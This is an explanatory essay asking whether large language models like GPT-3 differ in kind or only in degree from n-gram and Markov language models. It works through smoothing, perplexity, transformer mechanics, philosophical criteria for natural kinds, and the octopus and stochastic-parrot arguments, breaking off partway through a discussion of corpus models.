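# Do Large Language Models Differ in Kind from Earlier Probabilistic Language Models?

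## What a probabilistic language model is, from Markov to GPT-3

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Most language models work by giving a probability to each token that could come next. Programs for speech recognition, translation and spelling correction have used language models for decades. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also fit this definition. They are neural networks trained to predict the next token in very large bodies of text.

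People disagree about whether the newer systems differ from the older ones in kind or only in degree. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) calls a large model "essentially a language model" and identifies four ingredients that entered the field at different times: a probabilistic treatment of language, the representation of words as lists of numbers, neural networks, and large size. Those who see only a difference of degree will stress that the probabilistic treatment never changed, while those who see a difference of kind will usually point to the neural network or to what it can do once it is large enough. Both positions depend on what the older models were and which of their parts engineers later replaced.

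### The chain rule

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Schüle defines it as a probability distribution over whole sequences. These definitions describe the same object, because the chain rule of probability converts next-token probabilities into sequence probabilities:

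$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. A system that gives a probability for each possible next token after every possible beginning therefore gives a probability for every possible text. It can also generate text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

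The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because there are so many of them. In Schüle's example, a full table for sequences of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could need 10^50 separate numbers. An n-gram model avoids this by estimating the next token from only the previous n-1 tokens, so a bigram model (n = 2) uses one earlier token and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. The estimates come from counts in a corpus. For example, the estimated probability of "cat" after "the" is the number of times "the cat" occurs divided by the number of times "the" occurs.

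### A bigram model of three sentences

Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". A start marker goes before each sentence and an end marker after it, so that the model also covers where sentences begin and end. The counts are as follows.

| Previous token | Next token (count) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | the (3) | 1 |
| the | cat (2), dog (1) | 2/3, 1/3 |
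| cat | sat (1), ran (1) | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog | sat (1) | 1 |
| sat | end (2) | 1 |
| ran | end (1) | 1 |

So P(cat | the) = 2/3 and P(sat | cat) = 1/2, and the sentence "the cat sat" has probability 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. The other two sentences also have probability 1/3, so the three probabilities sum to 1. "The dog ran" has probability 1 × 1/3 × 0 × 1 = 0, because "ran" never follows "dog" in the corpus.

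"The dog ran" is good English, but it gets a probability of zero because of sparsity. A corpus contains only a small part of the token combinations that a language allows, and that part shrinks as n grows. An n-gram model can still assign a nonzero probability to a sentence that is not in its corpus, provided the corpus contains all the pieces. If the corpus also held "a dog ran", the model would join pieces of two sentences and give "the dog ran" a probability of 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/8. Koehn (2018), in *Machine Translation*, gives the example of a corpus that contains "i like to" but never "i like to smooth". A model built on raw counts of four-word sequences then assigns probability 0 to any sentence containing "i like to smooth".

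Smoothing repairs this by moving some probability from combinations that occurred to combinations that did not. The simplest method adds one to every count. The estimate for a pair becomes its count plus one, divided by the count of its first token plus the size of the vocabulary. The vocabulary here has six members, including the end marker, so P(ran | dog) rises from 0 to (0 + 1)/(1 + 6) = 1/7, and "the dog ran" as a whole gets 16/3969, or about 0.004. But the method is crude. "The cat sat" falls from 1/3 to 1/72, and most of the probability it loses goes to strings such as "the the" and "cat dog ran". As Koehn points out, unseen n-grams far outnumber seen ones, so even a small probability for each adds up to a large total. *Language Models* (Zettlemoyer, 2013) lists two less drastic families of methods. Interpolation mixes the bigram estimate with the word's overall frequency. Discounting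 subtracts a little from each observed count and redistributes the amount subtracted. Kneser-Ney smoothing, long the standard choice, is a discounting method.

Backoff instead turns to a shorter history when the longer one has no count. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced Stupid Backoff, a version for very large corpora that needs little computation. It multiplies the shorter estimate by a constant, usually 0.4. In the three sentences, "ran" makes up one of the twelve tokens, counting end markers, so its score after "dog" is 0.4 × 1/12 = 1/30. But "sat" keeps its full score of 1 after "dog", and with the other four tokens the total reaches 4/3, so the scores are not probabilities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which uses the scheme, acknowledges this but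 reports that it performs about as well as Kneser-Ney smoothing on very large corpora. The constant matters more when the corpus is small. *Goldfish* (2024), a project that trained models for 350 languages, limited its Stupid Backoff baselines to bigrams because longer n-grams back off so often that the results depend heavily on the constant.

### Loss and perplexity

Researchers compare two models by measuring how much probability each gives to text that neither was trained on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, and lower is better. On "the cat sat", the unsmoothed bigram model gives the four correct tokens (the last being the end marker) probabilities of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1. The negative base-2 logarithms of these are 0, 0.585, 1 and 0, so the loss is 0.396 bits per token.

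Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, here 2^0.396, or about 1.32. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The unsmoothed model has an infinite loss on "the dog ran", since the logarithm of zero has no finite value. With add-one smoothing, its perplexity on that sentence is 3.97, while its perplexity on "the cat sat" rises from 1.32 to 2.91. Smoothing makes the model worse on its own corpus but better on new text, which is what the model is meant to predict.

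Perplexities are comparable only for the same test text, divided into tokens in the same way. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) supplied a common test of this sort. A 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing scored 67.6 on it and one with Stupid Backoff 87.9, so at a billion words the cheap method had not yet caught up. (Strictly, scores that do not sum to one have no perplexity, and the second figure is only a rough guide.)

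### From letters to trillions of words

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov produced the first statistical model of a text to win an argument about probability. The Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov had claimed that the law of large numbers, by which averages settle down as observations accumulate, applies only to independent events. He therefore concluded from steady crime statistics that human acts are independent and free. Markov had proved in 1906 that averages can settle down for dependent events too. In January 1913 he presented a real example to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, using the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, sorted into vowels and consonants.

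Hayes (2013) reports Markov's counts in *First Links in the Markov Chain*. Markov found 8,638 vowels, so a letter picked at random is a vowel with probability 0.43. If neighbouring letters were independent, the text should contain about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but Markov counted 1,104. These totals imply that a vowel is followed by another vowel about 13 per cent of the time, and a consonant is followed by a vowel about 66 per cent of the time. Those two percentages define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. They also form a bigram model with a vocabulary of two tokens, though Markov did not use them as a language model. Link, in *Traces of the Mouth*, notes that Markov wanted to verify his theory on real material and did not comment on what the findings meant for language.

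Hao credits the invention of the language model to a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, which described what are now called n-gram models. Schüle traces the idea to Shannon's 1951 paper on how predictable printed English is. Speech recognition researchers put language models to practical use in the 1970s, above all Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM. The sound of an utterance often fits several strings of words, and a language model can rank them. In an example from Google's 2012 post *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*, a model should assign "pizza" a higher probability than "granola" after "new york".

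Speech recognisers also relied on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain of unobserved states, each of which emits an observable token with a certain probability. In a recogniser, the hidden states stand for speech sounds and the observations are measurements of the audio. For text, the states could be parts of speech. In the three earlier sentences, the hidden chain would run from article to noun to verb. One of the three nouns is "dog" and one of the three verbs is "ran", so the probability of "the dog ran" is 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability is no longer zero, even without extra data or a neural network, because "dog" and "cat" share a state and the model pools the evidence about what follows them. However, the model loses detail, because the choice of verb no longer depends on the noun.

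Meanwhile, the tables of counts grew. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* reported that such models were usually built from a few billion words at most, and that Google's researchers had assembled a corpus of one trillion words from public web pages. Brants and colleagues, also at Google, used up to 2 trillion tokens to build models with as many as 300 billion n-grams, which they already called "large language models" in the title of their 2007 paper. In 2024, *Infini-gram* returned to counting, using a trillion tokens, and removed the limit on n.

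### Neural networks in place of counts

More text fills in missing combinations, but in an n-gram table "dog" and "cat" are still separate entries, as unrelated as "dog" and "Tuesday". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first presented a different approach in 2000 and published it at length in 2003. Their model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in space, and a neural network turns the vectors of the last few words into probabilities for the next one. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, and the network then gives similar predictions after them. If "ran" is likely after "cat", it becomes fairly likely after "dog". Hidden states had a comparable effect, but vectors allow for degrees of similarity, so "dog" can be close to "cat" in some respects and to "wolf" in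 others.

This replaced the table but kept the short window, which is a handicap in sentences such as one Hao discusses, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A trigram model predicts the verb from "the cabinet" alone, so it will tend to give "is" a higher probability than "are". Recurrent neural networks address this by reading one token at a time and, after each token, updating a vector that summarizes everything so far. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge present this as a way to decide how much history to keep, which n-gram models leave open, because training determines what goes into the summary. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) adds that researchers had also tried to use more distant context without neural networks, for instance with cache models, which raise the probability of words that have recently appeared.

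On the billion-word benchmark, a recurrent network combined with a model that used 9-gram features reduced perplexity to 51.3, compared with 67.6 for the best-known counting method. Both used the same corpus, so the gain came from the change of method, not from extra text. But a recurrent network has to compress all the preceding text into one vector, and Hao notes that such networks have a mathematical bias towards short-distance relations.

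### How a transformer produces probabilities

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design for machine translation that does without the digest. It uses an operation called attention, in which each position in a text draws information directly from other positions. The steps below follow the Cambridge slides.

1. The program splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each in a learned table. It adds a second vector that encodes the position, because attention by itself takes no account of word order.
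2. From each position's vector the model computes three more, known as the query, the key and the value. To update a given position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each available position, which yields one score per position.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
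4. The new vector for the position is the average of the value vectors under these weights. A small neural network then processes each position separately.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 in many layers, each with its own parameters. From the last vector of the final layer it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns these scores into the probabilities of the next token.

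An n-gram table links a context to a prediction by a stored count, whereas a transformer generates its attention matrix, the full grid of weights between positions, from the input sequence itself (*An Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). As a result, the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. Schüle's example is "play", which the model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes how any position can also reach any other in a single step, where a recurrent network needs several, so in the sentence about the cabinet, "keys" is as easy to reach as "cabinet".

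The final softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so a transformer needs no separate smoothing step to avoid zeros. Whether the probability of "ran" after "the dog" is sensible depends on training.

Training still aims to make the training text as probable as possible. For a bigram table, counting and dividing gives the exact solution. No such formula exists for a neural network, so the program changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The Cambridge slides put Markov chains, recurrent networks and transformers on one timeline from 1913 to 2017 and describe all of them as learning by maximising the likelihood of the data. In transformers that write text, a mask blocks attention to later tokens, which would otherwise reveal the token to be predicted. With the mask, the model can also predict every position of a training text in one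 pass, whereas a recurrent network has to proceed token by token. This made it practical to train much larger networks. However, by Hao's account, transformers do worse than recurrent networks when training text is scarce and need more time and memory to generate text. Schüle also notes that the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length.

### The size of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a transformer of this type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. It has 96 layers, represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers and has a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it can take into account at once. Its design is nearly the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-2. On the Penn Treebank,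 a collection of text that predates the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 without any training on that collection. The previous best result under the same condition was 35.8. Brown and colleagues left out the billion-word benchmark because too much of it was in GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3 can't be compared directly with the counted 5-gram model, which scored 67.6. They were more interested in the tasks GPT-3 could carry out from a few examples in its input.

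OpenAI assembled a dataset of 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 and trained the model on 300 billion, repeats included. Both figures are in Brown and colleagues' paper, and later accounts differ in which one they report. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the 300 billion tokens processed in training, while *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the dataset's size, around 500 billion. The dataset had four kinds of sources: 410 billion tokens from a filtered archive of web pages called Common Crawl, 67 billion from two collections of books, 19 billion from pages gathered by following links, and 3 billion from Wikipedia. In training, OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often relative to their size. Common Crawl supplied 60 per cent of the mix, or about 180 billion tokens, so training used less than half of it, whereas the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

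GPT-3 learned from less text than the n-gram models of 2007 by either figure. Their corpus had 2 trillion tokens, more than six times the 300 billion that GPT-3 processed. Those models also stored more entries (300 billion n-grams) than GPT-3 has parameters, although a count for one particular phrase is hardly equivalent to a parameter that takes part in every prediction. GPT-3 uses far more computation for each prediction, which an n-gram model makes with little more than a lookup. The claim that large models are simply earlier models with more data is therefore false for this pair.

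Later models are larger and have much longer context windows, and their developers train them further after the prediction stage, but the basic form of the output is the same. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) still describes the output of a language-modelling network as a distribution over a vocabulary. The table compares GPT-3 with a trigram model.

| | Trigram model | GPT-3 | Changed? |
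|---|---|---|---|
| Output at each step | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | No |
| Probability of a whole text | Product of the steps, by the chain rule | Product of the steps, by the chain rule | No |
| Writing text | Draw a token, append it, repeat | Draw a token, append it, repeat | No |
| Aim of training | Make the training text as probable as possible | Make the training text as probable as possible | No |
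| Method of training | Count, divide and smooth | Adjust the parameters in many small steps | Yes |
| Context | The previous 2 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Form of a token | A separate symbol | A vector of 12,288 numbers | Yes |
| Source of a probability | A stored count | A computation through 96 layers | Yes |
| Context absent from the training text | Back off to a shorter one, or smooth | The same computation as for any other context | Yes |

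## What would count as a difference in kind

GPT-3 shares four of the nine features in the table above with a trigram model and differs in the other five. That count doesn't show whether they differ in kind, because anyone could add more similarities or differences to the table. Two things differ in degree when they have the same property in different amounts, as a pond and a lake do, and in kind when they belong to different classes, as a lake and a hurricane do. But any two things have some classes in common and not others (a lake and a hurricane can both flood a town), so a claim about kind needs a criterion for which classes matter.

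### Kinds as a basis for prediction

Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts categories such as "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with the category of round and green things. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can predict much about its anatomy, diet and behaviour, but can predict almost nothing else about an object from learning that it is round and green, since that class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. On this account, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties beyond those people use to identify them, usually because the properties are causally linked. Khalidi notes that many philosophers extend the idea to artefacts such as hand axes and canoes, so it can also cover language models.

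Some philosophers add a stricter requirement, listed among the proposed marks of a natural kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), that no smooth transition leads from one kind to another. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom falls between them. If all kinds were like this, gradual enlargement could never turn a model into a new kind of thing. Biological species are a problem for this requirement because they change gradually over many generations. Darwin concluded that species differ only in degree from varieties. The philosopher Richard Boyd and others instead treat species as clusters of properties with vague boundaries. Their view suits engineered things better, since a canoe and a ferry are different kinds of boat even though a designer could build intermediate cases.

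### More is different

The physicist Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, gave the best-known argument that a change of size can bring a change of kind. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct everything else. Large collections of particles have properties that call for new concepts and laws, and he considered the search for these as fundamental as particle physics.

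One of his examples is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms, forming a pyramid. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. A state of the molecule that doesn't change over time is therefore an equal mixture of the two pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and no one had observed it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, spirals in one direction and never flips. The same laws govern all four molecules and don't depend on left or right, yet a chemist can't describe the sugar properly without saying which way it spirals. The flipping slows gradually along the series, and by the end chemists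 need a concept that the laws alone did not supply.

A true description of a system's smallest steps may therefore leave out what matters about the whole. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. GPT-3 only computes the next token's probabilities, as a trigram model does, but the two could still differ in kind. Anderson's argument doesn't establish that they do, because someone still has to find the new concepts or laws in each case. Anderson also doubted whether the physics of simple matter offers a useful parallel for complex biological and cultural systems.

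Writers on AI have drawn the parallel anyway, often emphasising suddenness. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes Anderson's thesis as grounds to expect abrupt reorganisations in large networks. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell instead take "different" to refer to a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer can predict a liquid's flow from bulk properties such as total mass and pressure, without tracking every molecule's position and momentum, and this requires no sudden change. Their reading fits Anderson's series of molecules better, because the flipping rate falls step by step along the series. Anderson does discuss sharp transitions, but he ties their mathematical sharpness to the limit of infinitely large systems.

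For a language model, the corresponding discovery would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to billions of separate parameters. Krakauer and colleagues caution that, unlike atoms, which form a crystal without instruction, a trained network absorbs structure from an enormous body of text. If training in effect writes a program into the network piece by piece, performance may jump when the last piece is added, but they would not count that jump as the emergence of anything new.

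### Two ordinary examples

Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, points out that whether ice is water depends on the sense of "water". Ice is water if the word means the compound of hydrogen and oxygen, but not if it means the liquid phase of that compound. The difference in phase doesn't affect how much hydrogen a kilogram will yield, but it does affect whether someone can skate on it. The classification has also changed with theory. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black understood melting as a chemical reaction between ice and caloric, a supposed substance of heat, which would make ice and water two substances.

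Physical chemists use both classifications in a single formula, the phase rule of Willard Gibbs. If a system in equilibrium contains *c* independent substances in *f* phases, the number of conditions that can vary independently is

$$c - f + 2$$

For water vapour alone this gives 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so temperature and pressure can vary independently. For ice, liquid and vapour together it gives 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the three can coexist only at 0.01°C and a pressure of 4.58 millimetres of mercury. Ice and liquid water together add one to *c* and two to *f*. The prediction would fail if chemists insisted on counting them the same way in both, as either one kind of thing or two.

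A pocket calculator and a general-purpose computer are both electronic devices that manipulate digits, and either can multiply 12 by 7. They differ in the range of computations a user can run. An ordinary calculator has a fixed set of functions, and Krakauer and colleagues observe that it provides no way to modify its rules to create new capabilities. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that imitates the calculator. More digits or a faster chip would make the calculator better at arithmetic, but its user still couldn't program it.

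### Six criteria for language models

Two language models can likewise match by one criterion and differ by another. The table lists six criteria and, for each, the results that would count for or against a difference in kind.

| Criterion | Same kind if | Different kinds if |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical type | Both models turn a token sequence into probabilities for the next token | One model's output does not fit that form |
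| Class of computations | Each design, with suitable parameters, can reproduce the other's outputs | One design can carry out a task that the other cannot, whatever its parameters |
| Route to the probabilities | A rule based on counts of word sequences predicts the newer model's probabilities, even in unfamiliar contexts | Every such rule fails in unfamiliar contexts where the newer model still predicts well |
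| Tasks | The older model can do the same tasks, only less well | The newer model succeeds at tasks where the older one does no better than guessing, however large it is |
| Internal representation | The newer model's internal state records only patterns of words | The state also tracks what the text describes, and altering that record alters the predictions to match |
| What the probabilities are of | When either model gives a token 70 per cent, the token comes next in ordinary text about 70 per cent of the time | One model's probabilities depart from those frequencies and follow something else, such as which answers people prefer |

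Mathematical type is the easiest criterion to satisfy. Even a person who wrote down odds for every possible next word would satisfy it. Knowing that something belongs to this class lets us predict a few things about it, such as that we can compute its perplexity and generate text by sampling from it repeatedly, but not whether it will give "ran" a sensible probability after "the dog".

The class of computations concerns what a design could do, and the route to the probabilities concerns what a particular trained model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly separates the functions that networks can represent from the solutions that training selects. A transformer might be able to add numbers of any length that fits its context window, but training might still leave it with a patchwork of memorised sums. We could then infer little about that model from a theorem about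 transformers, or about the limits of transformers from the model's mistakes. Such theorems also depend on the resources they allow. A table with an entry for every possible context can store any predictions, but even for ten-word sequences it could need the 10^50 numbers of Schüle's example.

Success at tasks is the easiest thing to observe, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a model. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a trained system's outward behaviour can't establish that its internal organisation has changed. Internal representation therefore needs its own test, which should include an intervention. A network might not use the position of a chess piece even if a researcher can read it from the network's internal numbers, but it does use that information if changing those numbers changes the predicted moves in the right way. This criterion may also distinguish between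 older models, since a hidden Markov model with states for article, noun and verb represents parts of speech and a trigram table doesn't.

The last criterion can separate two versions of the same network. In the bigram model of three sentences, the 2/3 probability of "cat" after "the" is a frequency in a corpus. A base model, trained only to predict text, also estimates how text continues. Developers usually then train it further on human preferences or checked answers, after which its probabilities may no longer estimate how often people write a given word. The two versions have the same design and size, so they don't differ by the first two criteria.

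### Scale and architecture

People who call large language models a new kind of thing may mean their size or their use of neural networks. These are separate changes that allow four combinations, since a large or small model can be built with or without a neural network.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Counted tables | A trigram model of the 1990s | The 2007 models with up to 300 billion n-grams; *Infini-gram* |
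| Neural networks | Bengio's network of 2003; a small transformer | GPT-3 |

GPT-3 differs from a 1990s trigram model both in size and in using a neural network, so any other difference between them could come from the size, the network or the two together.

The large table of counts isolates the effect of size. If it can do what GPT-3 does, enough text is sufficient and a neural network isn't necessary. If it still fails where the trigram model failed, counting more text is not enough. The small network, trained on the same corpus as the trigram model, isolates the effect of architecture. If it can already handle new combinations of words, that ability does not depend on great size.

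Suppose, with invented figures, that the small table scores 10 per cent on a test, the large table 20, the small network 30 and the large network 90. The large network then scores 80 points more than the small table. Size alone accounts for 10 of those points and the network alone for 20. The remaining 50 (90 − 20 − 30 + 10) appear only when a network is also large, so neither scale nor architecture alone explains the whole difference. If the large table had scored 85 instead, size would explain nearly all of it.

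Real comparisons are more complicated, because "large" has several meanings. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a widely used definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, who measure scale by computation, number of parameters and amount of training text. These don't always increase together. The 2007 tables, for example, drew on more text than GPT-3 but needed far less computation for each prediction. Krakauer and colleagues make a related point about the analogy with freezing, which is that a physicist who cools water changes only the temperature, whereas someone who scales up a language model changes many interdependent quantities. The row for neural networks also covers several designs, and a recurrent network may differ from a transformer by some of the six criteria. A useful experiment therefore has to hold as much as possible fixed, for instance by training both models on the same corpus.

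### Is the question merely verbal?

One might object that the word "kind" is unnecessary here. On this view, once researchers have established what GPT-3 shares with a trigram model and where it differs, they have nothing more to learn, and the choice between "kind" and "degree" is a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two positions that support this objection. Conventionalists hold that a botanist's classes are no more natural than a cook's. The American philosopher W. V. Quine held that a mature science replaces the general notion of kind with more specific ones. Zoologists, for example, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor instead of asking how similar they are.

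The objection succeeds when the question is asked without a criterion, because two people can then agree on every fact about GPT-3 and still disagree about whether it is a new kind of thing. The six criteria are more specific notions of the sort Quine had in mind, and evidence could overturn the answer reached under each of them.

The classification still matters because people use it to predict what they have not yet observed. Even a class that rests on convention can support predictions. Khalidi gives the example of married men, who differ from unmarried men in life expectancy and political views in many societies, although only convention makes them married. Likewise, someone who thinks GPT-3 gets its probabilities the way an n-gram table does should expect it to fail when a question shares few word sequences with its training text. A person who thinks it works differently has no reason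 to expect that, and an experiment can show who is right.

Classifying models by one criterion supports only predictions that depend on that criterion. GPT-3 has the same mathematical type as a trigram model, so its next-token probabilities should sum to one. Predicting that GPT-3 will fail at the same tasks requires other evidence, about what it can compute or how it reaches its probabilities.

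## The argument that scale leaves the kind unchanged

People who regard large language models as bigger versions of earlier models usually start from what the models output. Their reasoning, the continuity argument, has four premises.

1. Any system that outputs a probability for each possible next token is a probability model of token sequences.
2. GPT-3 is such a system. Scaling up changed its training data, its number of parameters and its context window, but not what it outputs.
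3. When larger models write better text, their probability estimates have improved. They have not become a new kind of system.
4. A probability model of token sequences has no meaning, grammar or reasoning of its own. Any that seems to be in the text comes from the people who wrote the training data or from the people who read the output.

The conclusion is that GPT-3 differs from a trigram model only in degree.

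### What the first three premises establish

The first premise follows from the chain rule, and the second is true of GPT-3. Together they show that GPT-3 and a trigram model have the same mathematical type. The third premise adds very little, because any improvement in prediction counts as a better estimate, whatever produced it. Suppose one weather forecaster counts how often rain has followed a red sunset, and another solves equations for the movement of the air. Both give a probability of rain. The second forecaster's estimates are better, but she also gets them in a different way.

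The stronger conclusion, that nothing important has changed, therefore rests on the fourth premise. As a claim about all probability models, that premise is false. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) reproduces a small grammar by Noam Chomsky. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a noun phrase is "the" followed by a noun, and a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase. With two nouns ("man" and "ball") and two verbs ("hit" and "took"), these rules generate eight sentences. If each choice of noun or verb has probability 1/2, each sentence has probability 1/8, and after "the man", "hit" and "took" each have probability 1/2. This system therefore meets the definition of a language model even though it contains a grammar.

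A calculator can also meet the definition while still doing addition. A programmer could make it give "8" a probability of 0.99 after "3 + 5 =" and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other digits, which would make it a probability model of short strings.

Defenders can fairly reply that a person wrote the rules into these two systems, but nobody wrote any into GPT-3. This reply changes their premise, however. They are now claiming that a system that learns its probabilities from text alone can't acquire meaning, grammar or reasoning, and that claim needs its own argument.

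### Meaning, the octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relationship between form and something outside language, which in conversation is what the speaker intends to communicate (definitions repeated in Bender's 2024 lecture slides). Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this relationship, and they illustrate the point with a thought experiment about an octopus.

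1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It notices which words occur in similar contexts and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because O sends the sort of thing that B used to send.
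4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for it and asks how B's attempt turned out. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It may still get away with praising the idea, since B often did so.
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help in making a weapon. O can't work out what to do with sticks and a bear, and A discovers too late that the replies were empty.

Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned what the messages meant. A supplied the meaning when reading them.

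The last step is a prediction about behaviour, and it depends heavily on what O has read. If O had read the world's libraries, including their survival manuals, it might give A good advice. Elsewhere in the paper, Bender and Koller made the bolder prediction that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM", as a commenter on the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out. Large models now complete it easily.

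Bender and Koller's claim about meaning survives, because on their definition no correct answer could show that O, their octopus, has connected the word "coconut" with coconuts. But their argument depends only on what O has access to, so it applies to any learner that receives form alone, however sophisticated. Bender and Koller themselves assume that O is brilliant. The argument therefore can't show that GPT-3 works like an n-gram table. A pocket calculator also lacks meaning in this sense, and few people would conclude that it is the same kind of thing as a trigram model.

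Other writers reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object to treating language, meaning and understanding as uniform things that a system either has or lacks. They hold that language models acquire a structural understanding of language, and see no theoretical reason why this shouldn't count as real understanding. The essay *Mapping Latent Spaces* defends a humanities scholar's view that texts can have meaning without any one author's intention. Historians find such meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends. Neither reply shows that GPT-3 has meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but both make it less clear that lacking it settles how to classify the model.

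A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the continuity view its most famous phrase. The paper described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". This repeats the octopus paper's claim about meaning and adds a description of how a model produces text. The description fits an n-gram model almost literally, since such a model writes new sentences by joining pieces of old ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether GPT-3 does the same.

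The phrase "stochastic parrot" has lasted partly because people use it for both claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the critique philosophically undead because evidence has refuted some readings of it while others remain valid. Bender has since added another description, "synthetic text extruding machine", which she mentions in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. This description does not imply that models stitch text together, so evidence against stitching would not count against it.

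### Grammar and corpus models

Veres proposes calling large models "corpus models" instead of language models because he thinks they represent a particular body of text, including its biases and gaps. He notes that developers already treat the choice of text as crucial. They filter web pages by comparing them with edited sources such as Wikipedia, which he suspects indirectly reintroduces the linguist's idea of a grammatical sentence. Bender's slides use his term.

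Veres argues mainly from computer code. Programming languages have exact grammars, because people designed them that way. On a benchmark of programming problems, only about 3 per cent of the solutions that GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote for the introductory problems failed because of syntax errors. Nobody would infer from this that programming languages have no grammar. By the same reasoning, Veres argues, a model's success with English can't show that English has none.

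This is a good argument against linguists who treat neural networks as a refutation of grammar, but it doesn't show that the networks have failed to learn one. For that, Veres appeals to parsimony. He thinks the simplest hypothesis is that models handle English and code through the same mechanism, which isn't a grammar. But a single mechanism is just as compatible with a model that has learned rules for both. Veres accepts that networks can pick up hierarchical relationships "by some means other than a grammar", which is more than an n-gram table can do. In one of his examples, a recurrent network writing a mathematical document opened a proof and closed the block 13 lines later, though it wrongly labelled it a lemma. A trigram model would have had no record that a block was open.

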